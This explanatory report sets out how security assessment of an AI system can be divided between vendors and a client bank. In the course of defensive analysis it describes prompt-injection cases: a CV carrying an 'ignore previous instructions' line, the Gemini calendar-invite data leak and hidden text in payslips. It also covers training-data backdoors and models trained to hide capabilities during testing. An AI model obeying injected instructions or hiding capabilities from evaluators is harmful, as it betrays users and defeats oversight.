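# Who Should Assess the Security of an AI System: Dividing the Work Between Vendors and Clients

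## The parties, and what an AI security assessment covers

A security assessment of an AI system identifies and evaluates the ways an attacker could misuse, alter, steal from or disable it, and the defenses against those attacks. A company that writes and runs all its own software can in principle do the whole assessment itself, but AI systems usually involve several companies. One trains the model, another may run it on its computers, a third builds a product around it and a fourth uses the product. Each knows things about the system that the others do not, so someone has to decide who assesses what.

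This report uses an invented bank as its example throughout. The bank buys a loan-application assistant from a software firm that has never trained a model. The assistant reads the documents applicants send in, such as payslips and bank statements, looks up the applicants' records in the bank's systems, and recommends a decision to a loan officer. For each application, it sends text to a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue any text it receives). An AI company trained the model, and a cloud company runs it. Of these companies, the bank has a contract only with the software firm.

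### Vendors and clients

The AI company in this example is the model developer, the cloud company is the host, the software firm is the application supplier and the bank is the deployer. "Vendor" and "client", by contrast, describe the two sides of a single sale, so the application supplier is a client when it buys access to the model and a vendor when it sells the assistant to the bank. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project that publishes security guidance, likewise classes the application developer as both a provider to its users and a customer of the companies upstream.

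Other lists divide the chain into more roles. CoSAI has eight, and separates the company that supplies the computing infrastructure from the one that runs the model on it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), a catalogue of 243 security objectives, has five roles, including one for firms whose platforms connect models to a business's other systems. Four roles are enough for most purchases, provided the buyer remembers that two firms may share the role of host.

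The roles do not sort companies into kinds, either. Google trains the Gemini models, rents out models through its cloud platform Vertex AI, and offers Gemini as a finished assistant. A bank that deals with Google needs to know which of these it is buying. If the bank later licensed its loan assistant to smaller lenders, it would become a vendor itself. (The EU AI Act attaches legal duties to its own roles of "provider" and "deployer"; the names used here carry none.)

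### Four ways of buying AI

How much of an AI system a client can see depends heavily on what it bought. With a finished product, such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot or Salesforce Einstein, the vendor operates everything from the hardware to the user interface. The client chooses settings, decides which data goes in and trains its staff. The risks CoSAI lists for this arrangement include limited visibility into the model's behaviour and training data, and dependence on the vendor's safety systems.

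A client can instead call a model over an interface, through a service such as Amazon Bedrock or Azure AI Services, and build its own application on top. The client then writes the model's instructions and most of the safeguards around it, while others run the model and the machines. A client can also use an agent platform, such as LangChain Enterprise or CrewAI Enterprise. An agent is a system in which the model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. The platform vendor supplies the software that coordinates agents and connects them to other programs, and the client decides which tools its agents may use and when a person must step in.

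Last, a client can run a model with open weights. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. Some developers publish theirs for anyone to download, as with the Llama and Mistral models. The client runs the model on its own or rented machines and takes on nearly all the security work. It gains a great deal of control, but it can learn little from the weights about how the developer produced them. The downloaded file may also be dangerous. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance issued jointly with agencies in several other countries, cites 2025 research that found model files with malicious content on popular sharing platforms, where security checks had not flagged them.

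The bank in the example bought a finished product, while its supplier bought access to a model through an interface. So even within one system, the purchasing arrangement changes from one link in the supply chain to the next.

### Four groups of risk

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, define an AI security issue as any adversarial or accidental condition that undermines the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI systems and their parts. Accidents belong in the definition because a careless employee can expose as much data as a thief. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) sort risks by technique. They separate conventional hardware and software flaws from attacks that manipulate or steal the AI itself, and note that one often opens the way to the other. Sorting risks by where the weakness is located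 is more useful for dividing the work between companies, because the location largely determines who can find the weakness.

Some weaknesses are in the vendor's own security, which includes how it protects its clients' data, its model weights and its staff's access to both. These weaknesses need not involve AI. In November 2025 attackers took data from SitusAMC, a company that helps lenders originate and collect real-estate loans. According to PYMNTS's *Hackers Hit 'Necessary Plumbing' of Big Bank Mortgage Operations* (2025), the firm holds a large collection of personal data from loan applications, including Social Security numbers, and JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Morgan Stanley were reportedly among the banks it warned. Such breaches are common. Computer Weekly's *US breach reinforces need to plug third-party security weaknesses* (2025) cites a count by the risk-management company SecurityScorecard,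 in which supplier breaches had affected 96% of Europe's largest financial firms within twelve months, while only 7% had suffered a direct breach. The difference is large, even with the caveats that SecurityScorecard sells supplier monitoring and that "affected" can cover a lot.

AI companies are exposed in the same way. In October 2026 the startup Cathedral used flaws in third-party business software to get into sales, personnel and IT systems at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, it obtained contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners, but no model weights or source code.

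Other weaknesses are in the model. An attacker can poison the training data, for instance by planting text on web pages that a developer later collects. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) warns that a few well-made examples can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. A poisoned model in the bank's assistant might assess thousands of applications sensibly but favour any that contained a certain phrase, and ordinary testing would probably miss this.

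Models are also susceptible to prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in text the AI system reads so that the system acts for the attacker. The attack is possible because the application combines its own instructions and other people's content into a single prompt, and the model has no separate channels for instructions and data. The model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score a CV against the job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may well comply.

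David C's title draws a comparison with an older attack on databases, in which a visitor types commands into a web form. Programmers solved that problem by making the database treat whatever arrives in the form strictly as data. Language models have no equivalent setting, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions inside documents, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people reading them. Ordinary businesses also hide prompts to gain an advantage, and a loan applicant has at least as strong a motive to do so. According to PYMNTS's *How Hidden Prompts Are Influencing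 Enterprise AI Systems*, Microsoft counted 31 companies over 60 days that had hidden prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and links, some of which told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

How much harm an injected instruction can do depends on the integration, meaning the tools, permissions and data connections that the builder has given the model. *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, January 2026) describes an attack that researchers at Miggo Security found. The attacker sends the target a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the target later asks Gemini an ordinary question about the day's meetings, Gemini reads the invitation along with the other events, writes a summary of the target's private meetings into a new calendar event, and gives the target a harmless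 reply. In many company calendars, the attacker could open the new event. Google has since fixed the flaw. The attack relied on the model following the injected instructions, but the leak also needed an assistant that could both read private meetings and create events that outsiders could see.

The remaining weaknesses arise in daily use. On May 5, 2026, Community Bank, a regional bank in Pennsylvania, learned that customer information had been disclosed to an AI application it had not authorised. CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the parent company's filing with the US securities regulator, lists names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth among the data disclosed. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) presumes that an employee used the tool for help with work. No supplier's assessment would have caught this, because the bank had never approved the tool.

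A single attack can involve several parties. CoSAI gives the example of a prompt injection that makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database. It holds the model developer accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it, the host for keeping clients' processes separate, the application developer for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the deployer for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot could access. The breach is better read as four separate failures, each with one accountable party, than as a single shared failure.

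The developer's part of the system may be the hardest to fix. Nguyen and colleagues collected 312,868 security discussions from the code-sharing sites Hugging Face and GitHub and analysed 753 of them by hand. Problems with models and data often had no concrete solution, and the fixes that existed were often indirect. When an assessment finds a weakness in the model, the response will therefore often be to change the integration.

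### Assessing, informing, checking and paying

Being "responsible" for AI security can mean four things. The first is doing an assessment, which means running the tests or analysis and reaching a judgement. The second is supplying information that another party needs for its assessment, as a model developer does when it publishes a system card, a document that reports a model's tests, limits and safeguards. The third is checking whether someone else's assessment is sound. The fourth is bearing the loss when an assessment was wrong.

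Assessing, informing and checking are easily confused in practice. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes a questionnaire that a firm can use either to assess itself or to evaluate a vendor. If the bank sends it to the application supplier and files the completed form, the supplier has assessed itself and informed the bank, but nobody else has checked its answers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) call for an assessment at least once a year by assessors independent of the teams that build and run the system.

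A company that deploys an AI system can be made to pay for what the system tells customers. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer an answer about bereavement fares that contradicted the airline's policy, and a Canadian ruling made the airline pay $812.02. The case involved an error, not an attack. A security failure at a vendor can also hurt the client's reputation. After attackers took JPMorgan customer data from outside suppliers in November 2026, a consultant told reporters that customers don't distinguish between a bank and its vendor in a cyberattack, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan, Visa, Mastercard say third-party vendors targeted in cyberattack*.

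CoSAI wants each activity to have exactly one accountable party, which must answer for the work being done even if someone else does it. It leaves liability to law and contracts, so a table that lists the application supplier as accountable for access controls does not by itself entitle the bank to compensation if those controls fail.

### Who can see what in the bank's system

| Party | Can see | Ordinarily cannot see |
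|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, weights, results of its own tests | The bank's records, and the permissions the assistant has there |
| Host | Its own machines, the accounts that call the model, the traffic | How the developer trained the model; what the bank does with the output |
| Application supplier | Its code, its instructions to the model, the tools the assistant can use | Training data and weights; how loan officers treat a recommendation |
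| Bank (deployer) | Applicants' documents, its own records, the access it has granted, its officers' habits | The model, the host's machines, the supplier's code |

Contracts can change these divisions. A contract can set whether a host keeps the text that passes through it, and a supplier can agree to show the bank its logs.

Suppose an applicant adds white text to the white background of a payslip, telling the assistant to recommend approval and to copy another customer's income into its summary. Hiding text this way is an old trick from search-engine marketing, and Walsh (2026) notes in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that it has now turned up in a US court filing. The developer may know from its tests how often the model follows such text, but it has never seen the payslip. The application supplier knows whether the lookup tool can open any file other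 than the applicant's. Only the bank can find out whether the loan officer reads the payslip or just the summary.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues observe that security teams increasingly can see little or nothing of the environments where others train and run their AI. They advise such teams to write down and justify their assumptions about each component they cannot inspect. The bank's list would include "The lookup tool opens only the current applicant's file," an assumption the bank relies on but cannot check in the code, which the supplier holds.

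## Which party is best placed to assess which risk

The bank is assuming that the lookup tool opens only the current applicant's file. The application supplier could check this in its code, or the bank could hire someone to try to reach another customer's file through the assistant. Five tests help to decide who should do a task like this:

- Who has the information that the assessment needs?
- Who can fix what it finds?
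- Who can do it most cheaply?
- Who loses if the work is poor?
- Who has a reason to hide the result?

The criteria for choosing who assesses a risk often point to different parties. The supplier of the lookup tool wrote the code and can correct it, so it has the advantage on information, fixing flaws and cost. But the bank would suffer most from a leak, and a supplier that found a flaw after the sale might prefer to keep quiet about it.

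### Where the tests come from

The law professor Guido Calabresi addressed similar questions in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), arguing that the cost of an accident should generally fall on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". If a factory can prevent an injury with a $50 machine guard, while its workers could prevent it only by working at half speed, the factory should pay for injuries, because it will then buy the guard.

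Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned this into a test for courts. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, which US courts already used, a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost it less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. The court has to make that comparison itself. Hirschoff and Calabresi proposed that the court ask only which party was better placed to make the comparison and act on the result. Their test combines what a party knows, what it can fix, and the cost. A party that knows about a weakness but can't change anything is a poor choice, and so is one that could fix the weakness but would have to spend a great deal to find it.

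Often both sides can help reduce a risk. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares legal rules by the incentives they give people to reduce accident losses. In the standard model of such accidents, the injurer spends x on care and the victim spends y. The probability of an accident, p(x, y), falls as either spends more. The best outcome for society minimizes x + y + p(x, y)L, where L is the loss from an accident, and usually both parties spend something. An injurer who must always pay full compensation has good reason to be careful, but the victim then has none. Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if its care fell below a set standard. It therefore meets the standard, and the victim, who bears the remaining losses, takes care too.

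Likewise, if the supplier reimbursed the bank for every loss, the bank would have little reason to restrict what the assistant can open. Shavell's analysis assumes that the parties are indifferent to risk and that the legal system costs nothing to run. A negligence rule also requires a court to know how much care is enough, and AI security has few settled standards for that.

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) applies economic reasoning to computer security, including fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had less fraud because they spent more effectively. The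 European banks had the information and ability to fix their machines, but they didn't bear the losses.

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, as a case of information asymmetry, in which sellers know more than buyers. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a lemon will offer only an average price. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality falls and buyers offer even less, until mostly lemons remain. Software buyers can rarely tell a secure product from an insecure one either, so a vendor that spends heavily on security has trouble charging for it.

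### A weakness that 500 clients share

Suppose a developer has 500 clients, and there is a 10% probability that its model has a certain weakness. If nobody finds the weakness, it costs each client $100,000. All the clients use the same model, so either none of them loses anything or together they lose $50 million. The expected loss is $5 million. The developer has a $300,000 test that finds 80% of such weaknesses, so running it reduces the expected loss by $4 million.

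Whether the developer runs the test depends on how much of the loss it bears. If it bears 5%, through refunds and lost business, the test would save it only $200,000 but cost $300,000, so the developer does not run it.

A client could test the model, but only with black-box testing, which means sending inputs and studying outputs without seeing the model's weights, training data or code. If this costs $40,000 and finds 30% of the weaknesses, testing would save the client about $3,000 (10% of 30% of $100,000, ignoring the small part that the developer would reimburse), so no client tests either. If all 500 clients tested anyway, they would spend $20 million in total, and each would still miss 70% of the weaknesses.

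The clients could instead split the cost of the developer's test, which would come to $600 each and save each of them about $8,000. Even if only forty clients joined, they could pay $7,500 each and still save slightly more than they spend. But a client that pays nothing also gets the safer model, so each would prefer that the others pay.

The developer could also run the test and add $600 to each client's bill. It would then face Akerlof's problem, because a competitor can skip the test, describe its model as thoroughly tested and charge $600 less. A client who can't check that claim may well choose the competitor.

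The remaining option is to make the developer bear more of the loss. In this example, the developer breaks even on testing if it bears 7.5% of the losses, since 7.5% of $4 million is $300,000. That is a small change, but the example is favourable. If the weakness had a probability of 2%, the test would save only $800,000, and the developer would have to bear 37.5% of the losses before testing paid. Developers therefore have the least financial reason to look for rare weaknesses, such as a planted backdoor. If the developer also had only 30 clients, the test would save them $240,000 in total, which is less than it costs, so nobody should run it.

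The $3,000 is a high estimate, because all these savings also depend on somebody acting on the finding. A developer can retrain the model or filter its output, though Nguyen and colleagues found that many reported model problems had no concrete solution. A client that finds the weakness can only work around it or stop using the feature.

### A flaw in one client's set-up

The result is different for a flaw in the integration. Suppose a client has connected the model to its own records, and there is a 30% chance that the connection has a serious flaw, which would cost the client $200,000. The client can run a test for $25,000 that finds 70% of such flaws. Testing saves the client an expected $42,000, or $17,000 after paying for the test.

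The client should test the AI system's security in the client's own set-up. To do this test, the vendor would first have to spend $90,000 rebuilding that set-up, with its accounts, permissions and sample documents. Even if the vendor then found every flaw, it would prevent an expected loss of only $60,000.

Making the vendor fully liable would make matters worse, because neither party would test. The vendor would pay an expected $60,000 in compensation rather than spend $90,000 on testing, and would presumably raise its price to cover this. The client, certain of compensation, would have no financial reason to run its own $25,000 test, which is Shavell's problem of the fully compensated victim.

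The main difference between the two examples is the number of clients that share the weakness. Testing the model costs the developer the same whether it has 50 clients or 500, so a common supplier should usually test what its clients share, and each client should test what is specific to its own setup. An integration usually has both shared and client-specific parts. For example, the supplier's lookup tool may be identical at every lender that buys it, while the permissions on the bank's records are specific to the bank.

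| What the bank needs to know | Best placed to test | Main reason | What the tester needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the model obey text hidden in a document? | Model developer | All its clients use the same model | The kinds of document that clients send |
| Can the lookup tool open another applicant's file? | Application supplier | It wrote the code and can correct it | How the bank identifies and stores its files |
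| Does the assistant have wider access than it needs? | Bank | It grants the access | A list of the records the tool uses |
| Can another client of the host read the bank's traffic? | Host | It controls the machines | Which traffic contains personal data |
| Do loan officers approve whatever the assistant recommends? | Bank | It employs the officers | How often the assistant is wrong |

### What a client cannot see

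The table depends on the parties sharing information, and they often don't. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines how regulation works when firms use AI systems that act without human approval. Regulation usually relies on a regulated firm being able to predict and control the risks its activities create. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm that uses somebody else's AI may not even know about these risks.

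One problem is that companies along the supply chain keep what they know to themselves, most likely to protect commercially confidential information. A law or a contract can require them to share it.

A company may also create a risk without knowing it. A disclosure duty doesn't help here, because the company has nothing to disclose. A developer that never tested for instructions hidden in payslips can truthfully report no known problem with them. Finding such risks requires more testing, and the 500-client example suggests that the developer should usually do it.

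The last reason is that some risks arise from how several companies' technology interacts, and appear only once the system is in use. Each supplier might test its own part competently and find nothing. For example, a host might keep logs for 30 days while a supplier's tool writes full bank statements into them. Each choice may be reasonable alone, but together they create a store of applicants' data that neither company planned. The party that can see the assembled system has to look for these problems. In the example, that is mostly the bank, with help from the application supplier.

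Reed and colleagues would keep primary responsibility with the regulated firm, but would also assign responsibility to others according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These criteria are close to the tests above, though they leave out cost. Microsoft, which sells cloud services and AI products, funded the research. The proposal would bring more suppliers under regulation, so it is hard to see as a favour to Microsoft.

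The same researchers explain why firms may prefer not to monitor their AI closely. Close monitoring produces detailed evidence that a regulator can use against a firm, while a firm that monitors very little can plausibly plead ignorance. This applies to both vendors and clients. A rule that penalizes companies only for what they knew, and not for what they should have found out, gives them a reason not to look.

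### Whom experts hold responsible

Experts broadly put most of the responsibility upstream, as one might expect if the cheapest tester is often there. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants answered anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, they rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each of 24 AI risks, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). The risks included security vulnerabilities in AI systems, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about.

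Developers of general-purpose models received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also rated highly. Companies that provide computing or data rated comparatively low. Users of AI systems rated moderate at most, although they and the public were the most exposed to harm. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the actors most responsible for the risks have weak incentives to address them. The developer in the 500-client example is in the same position.

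On security, one panellist objected to what they called the consensus view, that model developers are primarily responsible. They argued that the vulnerability is in the whole AI system, so the company deploying it has to manage its security, and that "no system is expected to secure itself". Another expert, who made much the same point as David C about how models read prompts, argued that only safeguards outside the model can reduce the risk. That favours giving more of the work to whoever builds and configures the application.

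The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and collected one rating for all three. Two experts could agree on all the facts and still give different ratings, because one focused on developers causing most of the weaknesses and the other on deployers being best able to limit the damage. The experts also rated responsibility for *addressing* a risk, which includes more than assessing it. The results support giving developers substantial duties, but they don't show who should test the permissions on a bank's database.

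The panel also included few of the people to whom it assigned most of the responsibility, since frontier AI companies employed only nine of the experts and universities employed 102. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which is more likely to be a client than a vendor in this market, paid for the study and reviewed its design, though the researchers say it did not influence the results.

### Can vendors judge themselves?

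Vendors profit from good results, which is the obvious objection to giving them so much of the testing. A vendor that finds a serious weakness the week before a launch has to delay the launch, disclose the weakness or release the system without disclosing it. Vendors therefore appear to be the worst choice on the last of the five tests.

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, take this objection seriously. Their paper, which the Oxford Martin School published, asks who should create the tests that measure what AI models can do and how well their safeguards work. They compare four approaches:

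- Government AI safety institutes can develop the tests themselves. They are independent and have access to classified information, but this is expensive and does little to help other evaluators develop.
- The institutes can work with contracted experts, which brings in specialist skills but takes coordination.
- Institutes or AI companies can fund third parties to work alone. This encourages experiments and repeat studies, with less control over quality.
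- AI companies can do the work. They have a great deal of expertise and can do it cheaply, but they have a conflict of interest.

Thurnherr and colleagues choose an assessor in two stages. They first look for actors capable of the work, using criteria that include expertise in the risk and in the testing method, security clearance, access to the model, and money. Among the capable actors, they then ask who would be fastest and who is independent enough, given how important it is to prevent the harm. Urgency can outweigh other criteria if the harm could come soon and no adequate test exists. If a capable actor's interests differ from the public's, they ask whether a public body could detect that the actor's test did not work, and how long that would take.

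Who should develop a test depends on the risk. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may need classified information and deep access to the model, so the paper suggests that governments develop it in-house. For black-box tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, it suggests funding several third parties and possibly also requiring AI companies to develop tests that others can verify.

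The paper is about dangers to the public, while a bank buying software has narrower concerns. The paper also doesn't cover who can fix the problems a test finds, which matters a lot to a buyer. But its question about verification suggests that the objection can be answered by giving testing and checking to different parties. The developer can test the model, because it has the access and the expertise. Someone else can then read the records, rerun a sample of the tests, or plant a known weakness in a copy of the model and see whether the developer's test finds it.

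In the 500-client example, even if checking cost as much as the original test, the two together would cost $1,200 per client, far less than the $8,000 each client saves. Checking should usually cost less than the original test because the checker doesn't have to design everything from the beginning.

The split has limits, though. A checker that depends on the vendor for income also has a conflict of interest. One that sees only completed reports won't learn about tests that the developer never ran, or ran and dropped. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to register certain safety tests in advance, which would reveal missing results. They also note research in which people prompted or trained models to hide particular capabilities during testing. A checker should therefore confirm that the model it examines is the one that clients use.

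Splitting the work therefore works well when an outsider can tell a sound test from a poor one. When that is very difficult and the harm would be severe, independence should matter more than cost, and someone other than the vendor should also run the test. The split is enough for most of what the bank needs to know about its loan assistant.

Clients also have reasons to hide what their tests find. If the bank's test shows that the bank gave the assistant access to every customer's file, the finding weakens any claim the bank might later make against the supplier. The lending department may also be keen to launch. So the bank's security staff, or someone else outside the lending department, should check the bank's tests.

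### What vendors need to know about their clients

A vendor can't test for uses it doesn't know about, so the bank should tell the application supplier which documents applicants send, which records the assistant can access and what a loan officer does with its recommendation. The bank has no contract with the developer, so the supplier should pass on the relevant parts. None of this requires exposing applicants' data, because a tester can learn a lot from a description such as "scanned payslips, some of them photographed on a phone".

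If the bank misdescribes how it will use the assistant, the vendor's assessment may be sound but irrelevant. For example, a vendor that tested the assistant as an adviser to loan officers has learned little about how safe it would be if the bank let it reject applicants automatically.

Some vendors also vet their clients before selling to them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, states that the model is available only to vetted organisations. The same underlying model is on general sale as Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is more useful to security teams and researchers, and for the same reason more dangerous if a client misuses it. Much of the harm would fall on outsiders, so neither the client's caution nor the price it pays reliably protects them.

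Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes how security teams apply for different levels of access to a model's capabilities. Each organisation gives details of itself and the person applying, describes its security work, and attests that it has the security controls required for the level it wants. Anthropic also considers whom the work is ultimately for, and whether someone could divert the model's capabilities or compel access to them. For the highest level, Anthropic and the US government together review every organisation in depth.

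An attestation is the client's judgement of itself, so here the vendor has to rely on the other party's self-assessment, as clients usually do. Anthropic again adds checks. It verifies identities, keeps data by default so that it can monitor for misuse, and can narrow or withdraw access later. These checks also depend on what the host supports. The scheme requires human review of automated safety warnings by default, but Amazon Bedrock does not yet support this, so Anthropic offers the scheme there only to certain customers.

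An approved firm can use the model on its own code and systems, but it needs separate approval for each service in which its staff use the model to do security work for customers. The firm must describe how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and a company officer must sign off. Customers may receive a report or corrected code, but they may not prompt the model or see its raw output. As of October 2026, Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for products that customers operate themselves.

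## Dividing the work under different ways of buying AI

The bank can record who does which security work in a responsibility matrix, a table that lists the parts of an AI system and the party responsible for each. The idea comes from cloud computing. Chuvala (2026), in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, traces it to Amazon's cloud business, which more than fifteen years ago set out how it and its customers would divide security work. Manral (2023), in *Generative AI*, proposed a version for language models, and Microsoft publishes one for its own AI services. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) extends both.

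### Building a matrix

The bank first lists the components of its loan assistant, such as the model, the lookup tool, the filter on incoming documents and the accounts that loan officers use. It then names the parties, including the developer and the host, with which it has no contract. For each component, it picks one accountable party and records the evidence that party must produce.

CoSAI marks each party as accountable, responsible (doing the work), supporting or not involved. For the system that controls who can log in, it makes the cloud platform responsible and the organisation using the AI accountable. In the bank's case, the host runs the log-in system, but the bank is accountable if a former employee's account still works.

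Making only one party accountable for each component prevents overlaps. If the bank and its supplier are both accountable for finding hidden text in payslips, each can assume the other is doing it. If two parties both have good reason to be accountable for a component, the component is usually too broad. For example, "access to customer records" can be split into the requests the lookup tool can make, which the supplier controls, and the records the tool's account is allowed to open, which the bank controls.

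In CoSAI's timetable, an organisation has 30 days to list its AI systems and vendors, find the components that nobody owns and negotiate with the vendors. Over the next 90 days it writes the matrix into contracts and rehearses an incident. The bank could do this with its application supplier. But it does not negotiate or sign contracts with the developer, so a duty it assigns to the developer in the matrix is binding only if the developer has promised the same thing to somebody else in the chain.

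### Five layers and four ways of buying

CoSAI sorts the components into five layers. "Business and usage" covers an organisation's rules for its AI, the regulations it must follow and its staff training. "Information" covers the data, including anything employees paste into unapproved tools. "Application" is the product around the model, and "platform" is the infrastructure that runs the model. "Model provider" covers how the developer trains, tests and documents the model.

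The client's part in each layer depends on what it bought. CoSAI's four operating models match the four ways of buying AI described earlier, and these are its entries for the client:

| Layer | Finished product | Model on a managed platform | Agent platform | Client runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Shared | Client | Client | Client |
| Information | Shared | Shared | Shared | Client |
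| Application | Shared | Shared | Shared | Client |
| Platform | Shared | Shared | Shared | Client |
| Model provider | Not applicable | Model evaluation | Shared | Client |

CoSAI's table also has a line for the vendor in each layer, and all twenty entries are "provider-managed". The key defines this as the provider owning and operating the layer. It defines "customer-owned", shortened to "Client" above, as the customer having full accountability, with no default controls from the provider. The table therefore lists both sides as the owner in seven of the twenty combinations. In another eleven, it pairs "provider-managed" with "shared", although Chuvala takes the one-owner rule to mean that "shared" is never a valid final answer.

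The most likely explanation is that the vendor's line covers whatever the vendor runs at that layer, however little. When a client runs its own model on rented machines, CoSAI's longer description assigns the vendor computing, storage and networks at the platform layer, and the client everything from the operating system upwards. This sensibly gives each part one owner. *CoSAI Wizards*, an interactive version of an earlier draft, also treats "shared" as doing or supporting the work without being accountable for it. So the rule probably still holds and the labels are wrong, but a client that copied the table into a contract would end up with contradictory terms.

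CoSAI follows its own rule in its more detailed tables, which list 17 components with exactly one accountable party each. But that party stays the same however the client bought the AI. For example, the developer is accountable for fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data), even if a client downloads the weights and fine-tunes the model itself, which the developer may not know about. A client can take its list of components from these tables, but should decide who is accountable for each based on how it bought the AI.

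Naming the operating model does not replace this work, because two companies could agree on the name and still disagree about who checks the AI model. CoSAI uses "infrastructure as a service" for clients that run their own models. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) uses nearly the same label for organisations that build agents on top of models, and makes the model's provider responsible for its integrity.

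### The client's part in judging the model

With a finished product, CoSAI marks the model layer "not applicable" for the client, because the vendor supplies the model as part of the product. On a managed platform, the client's task is "model evaluation". It has to judge which model in a catalogue is good enough for its purpose, while the developer remains responsible for how it trained the models. On an agent platform, CoSAI marks the layer "shared" but does not explain how the two sides divide it. A client that runs a model itself is responsible for procuring, licensing and deploying it, and for its safety. CoSAI also holds that client fully accountable for the model's behaviour and for the governance of its training data.

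The entries at both ends are overstated. The bank bought a finished product, but somebody still had to evaluate the model inside it. That was the supplier's job, because the supplier bought access to the model on a managed platform, and the bank can ask to see the evaluation. At the other end, a client that downloads a model can't meaningfully take responsibility for training data it has never seen. It can take responsibility for choosing the model, for checking that the file is the one the developer published, and for what it connects the model to.

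### What vendors must produce

CoSAI sets a minimum list of evidence for each type of vendor:

| Vendor | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Model card (similar to a system card), training data documents, bias evaluations, red-team results, list of software components |
| Host | SOC 2 Type II report, summary of a penetration test, commitments on incident response |
| Agent platform | Documents on how agents behave and how a person can override them, SOC 2 Type II report |
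| Vendor of a finished product | Everything above that applies to its product |

A SOC 2 Type II report gives an independent auditor's findings on whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. In a penetration test, testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Because of the last line of the table, the bank can ask its supplier for the developer's and host's documents as well as the supplier's own.

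A developer could produce everything on its list without outside involvement, whereas hosts and agent platforms need an auditor. Yet developers need outside review more, because clients are least able to reproduce their evidence and they have the usual reasons to play down a bad result. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) argues that existing frameworks name owners but lack independent proof of the kind that SOC reports brought to cloud computing. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines ask for more, calling for yearly independent assessments of model developers as well.

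### Agents that need less supervision

CoSAI also shifts accountability as an agent acts more independently. Its scale has six levels, adapted from one for self-driving cars:

| Level | What people do | Who is accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Carry out or start every action | The client |
| 2 | Approve each plan before the agent acts | The application supplier |
| 3 | Watch the agent work within set limits | The application supplier |
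| 4 | Handle only the exceptions | The application supplier and the agent platform, jointly |
| 5 | Review what the agent did afterwards | The application supplier and the agent platform, jointly |

Joint accountability at levels 4 and 5 breaks the one-owner rule again. The client is still accountable for the limits on what the agent may do and for when a person must step in. These levels also require more evidence. Levels 2 and 3 require quarterly tests that a person can override the agent. At levels 4 and 5, the emergency stop is tested monthly or after each deployment, and CoSAI recommends that organisations with level 5 agents also run red-team exercises at least quarterly.

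The bank's assistant spans more than one level. A loan officer approves each lending decision, which is level 2, but nobody approves each lookup in the bank's records, which is closer to level 3. If the bank let the assistant reject weak applications by itself and sent officers only the unusual cases, the assistant would reach level 4.

Under CoSAI's scheme, the agent's vendors would then share accountability for its behaviour, even though the bank made the change and saved its officers' time. This is fair only if the vendors agreed to the new use and had a chance to test it and set a price. Otherwise the bank could pass a risk to them by changing a setting. CoSAI advises clients to get contract clauses on accountability from agent platforms at level 5, but the bank would need an agreement well before that level.

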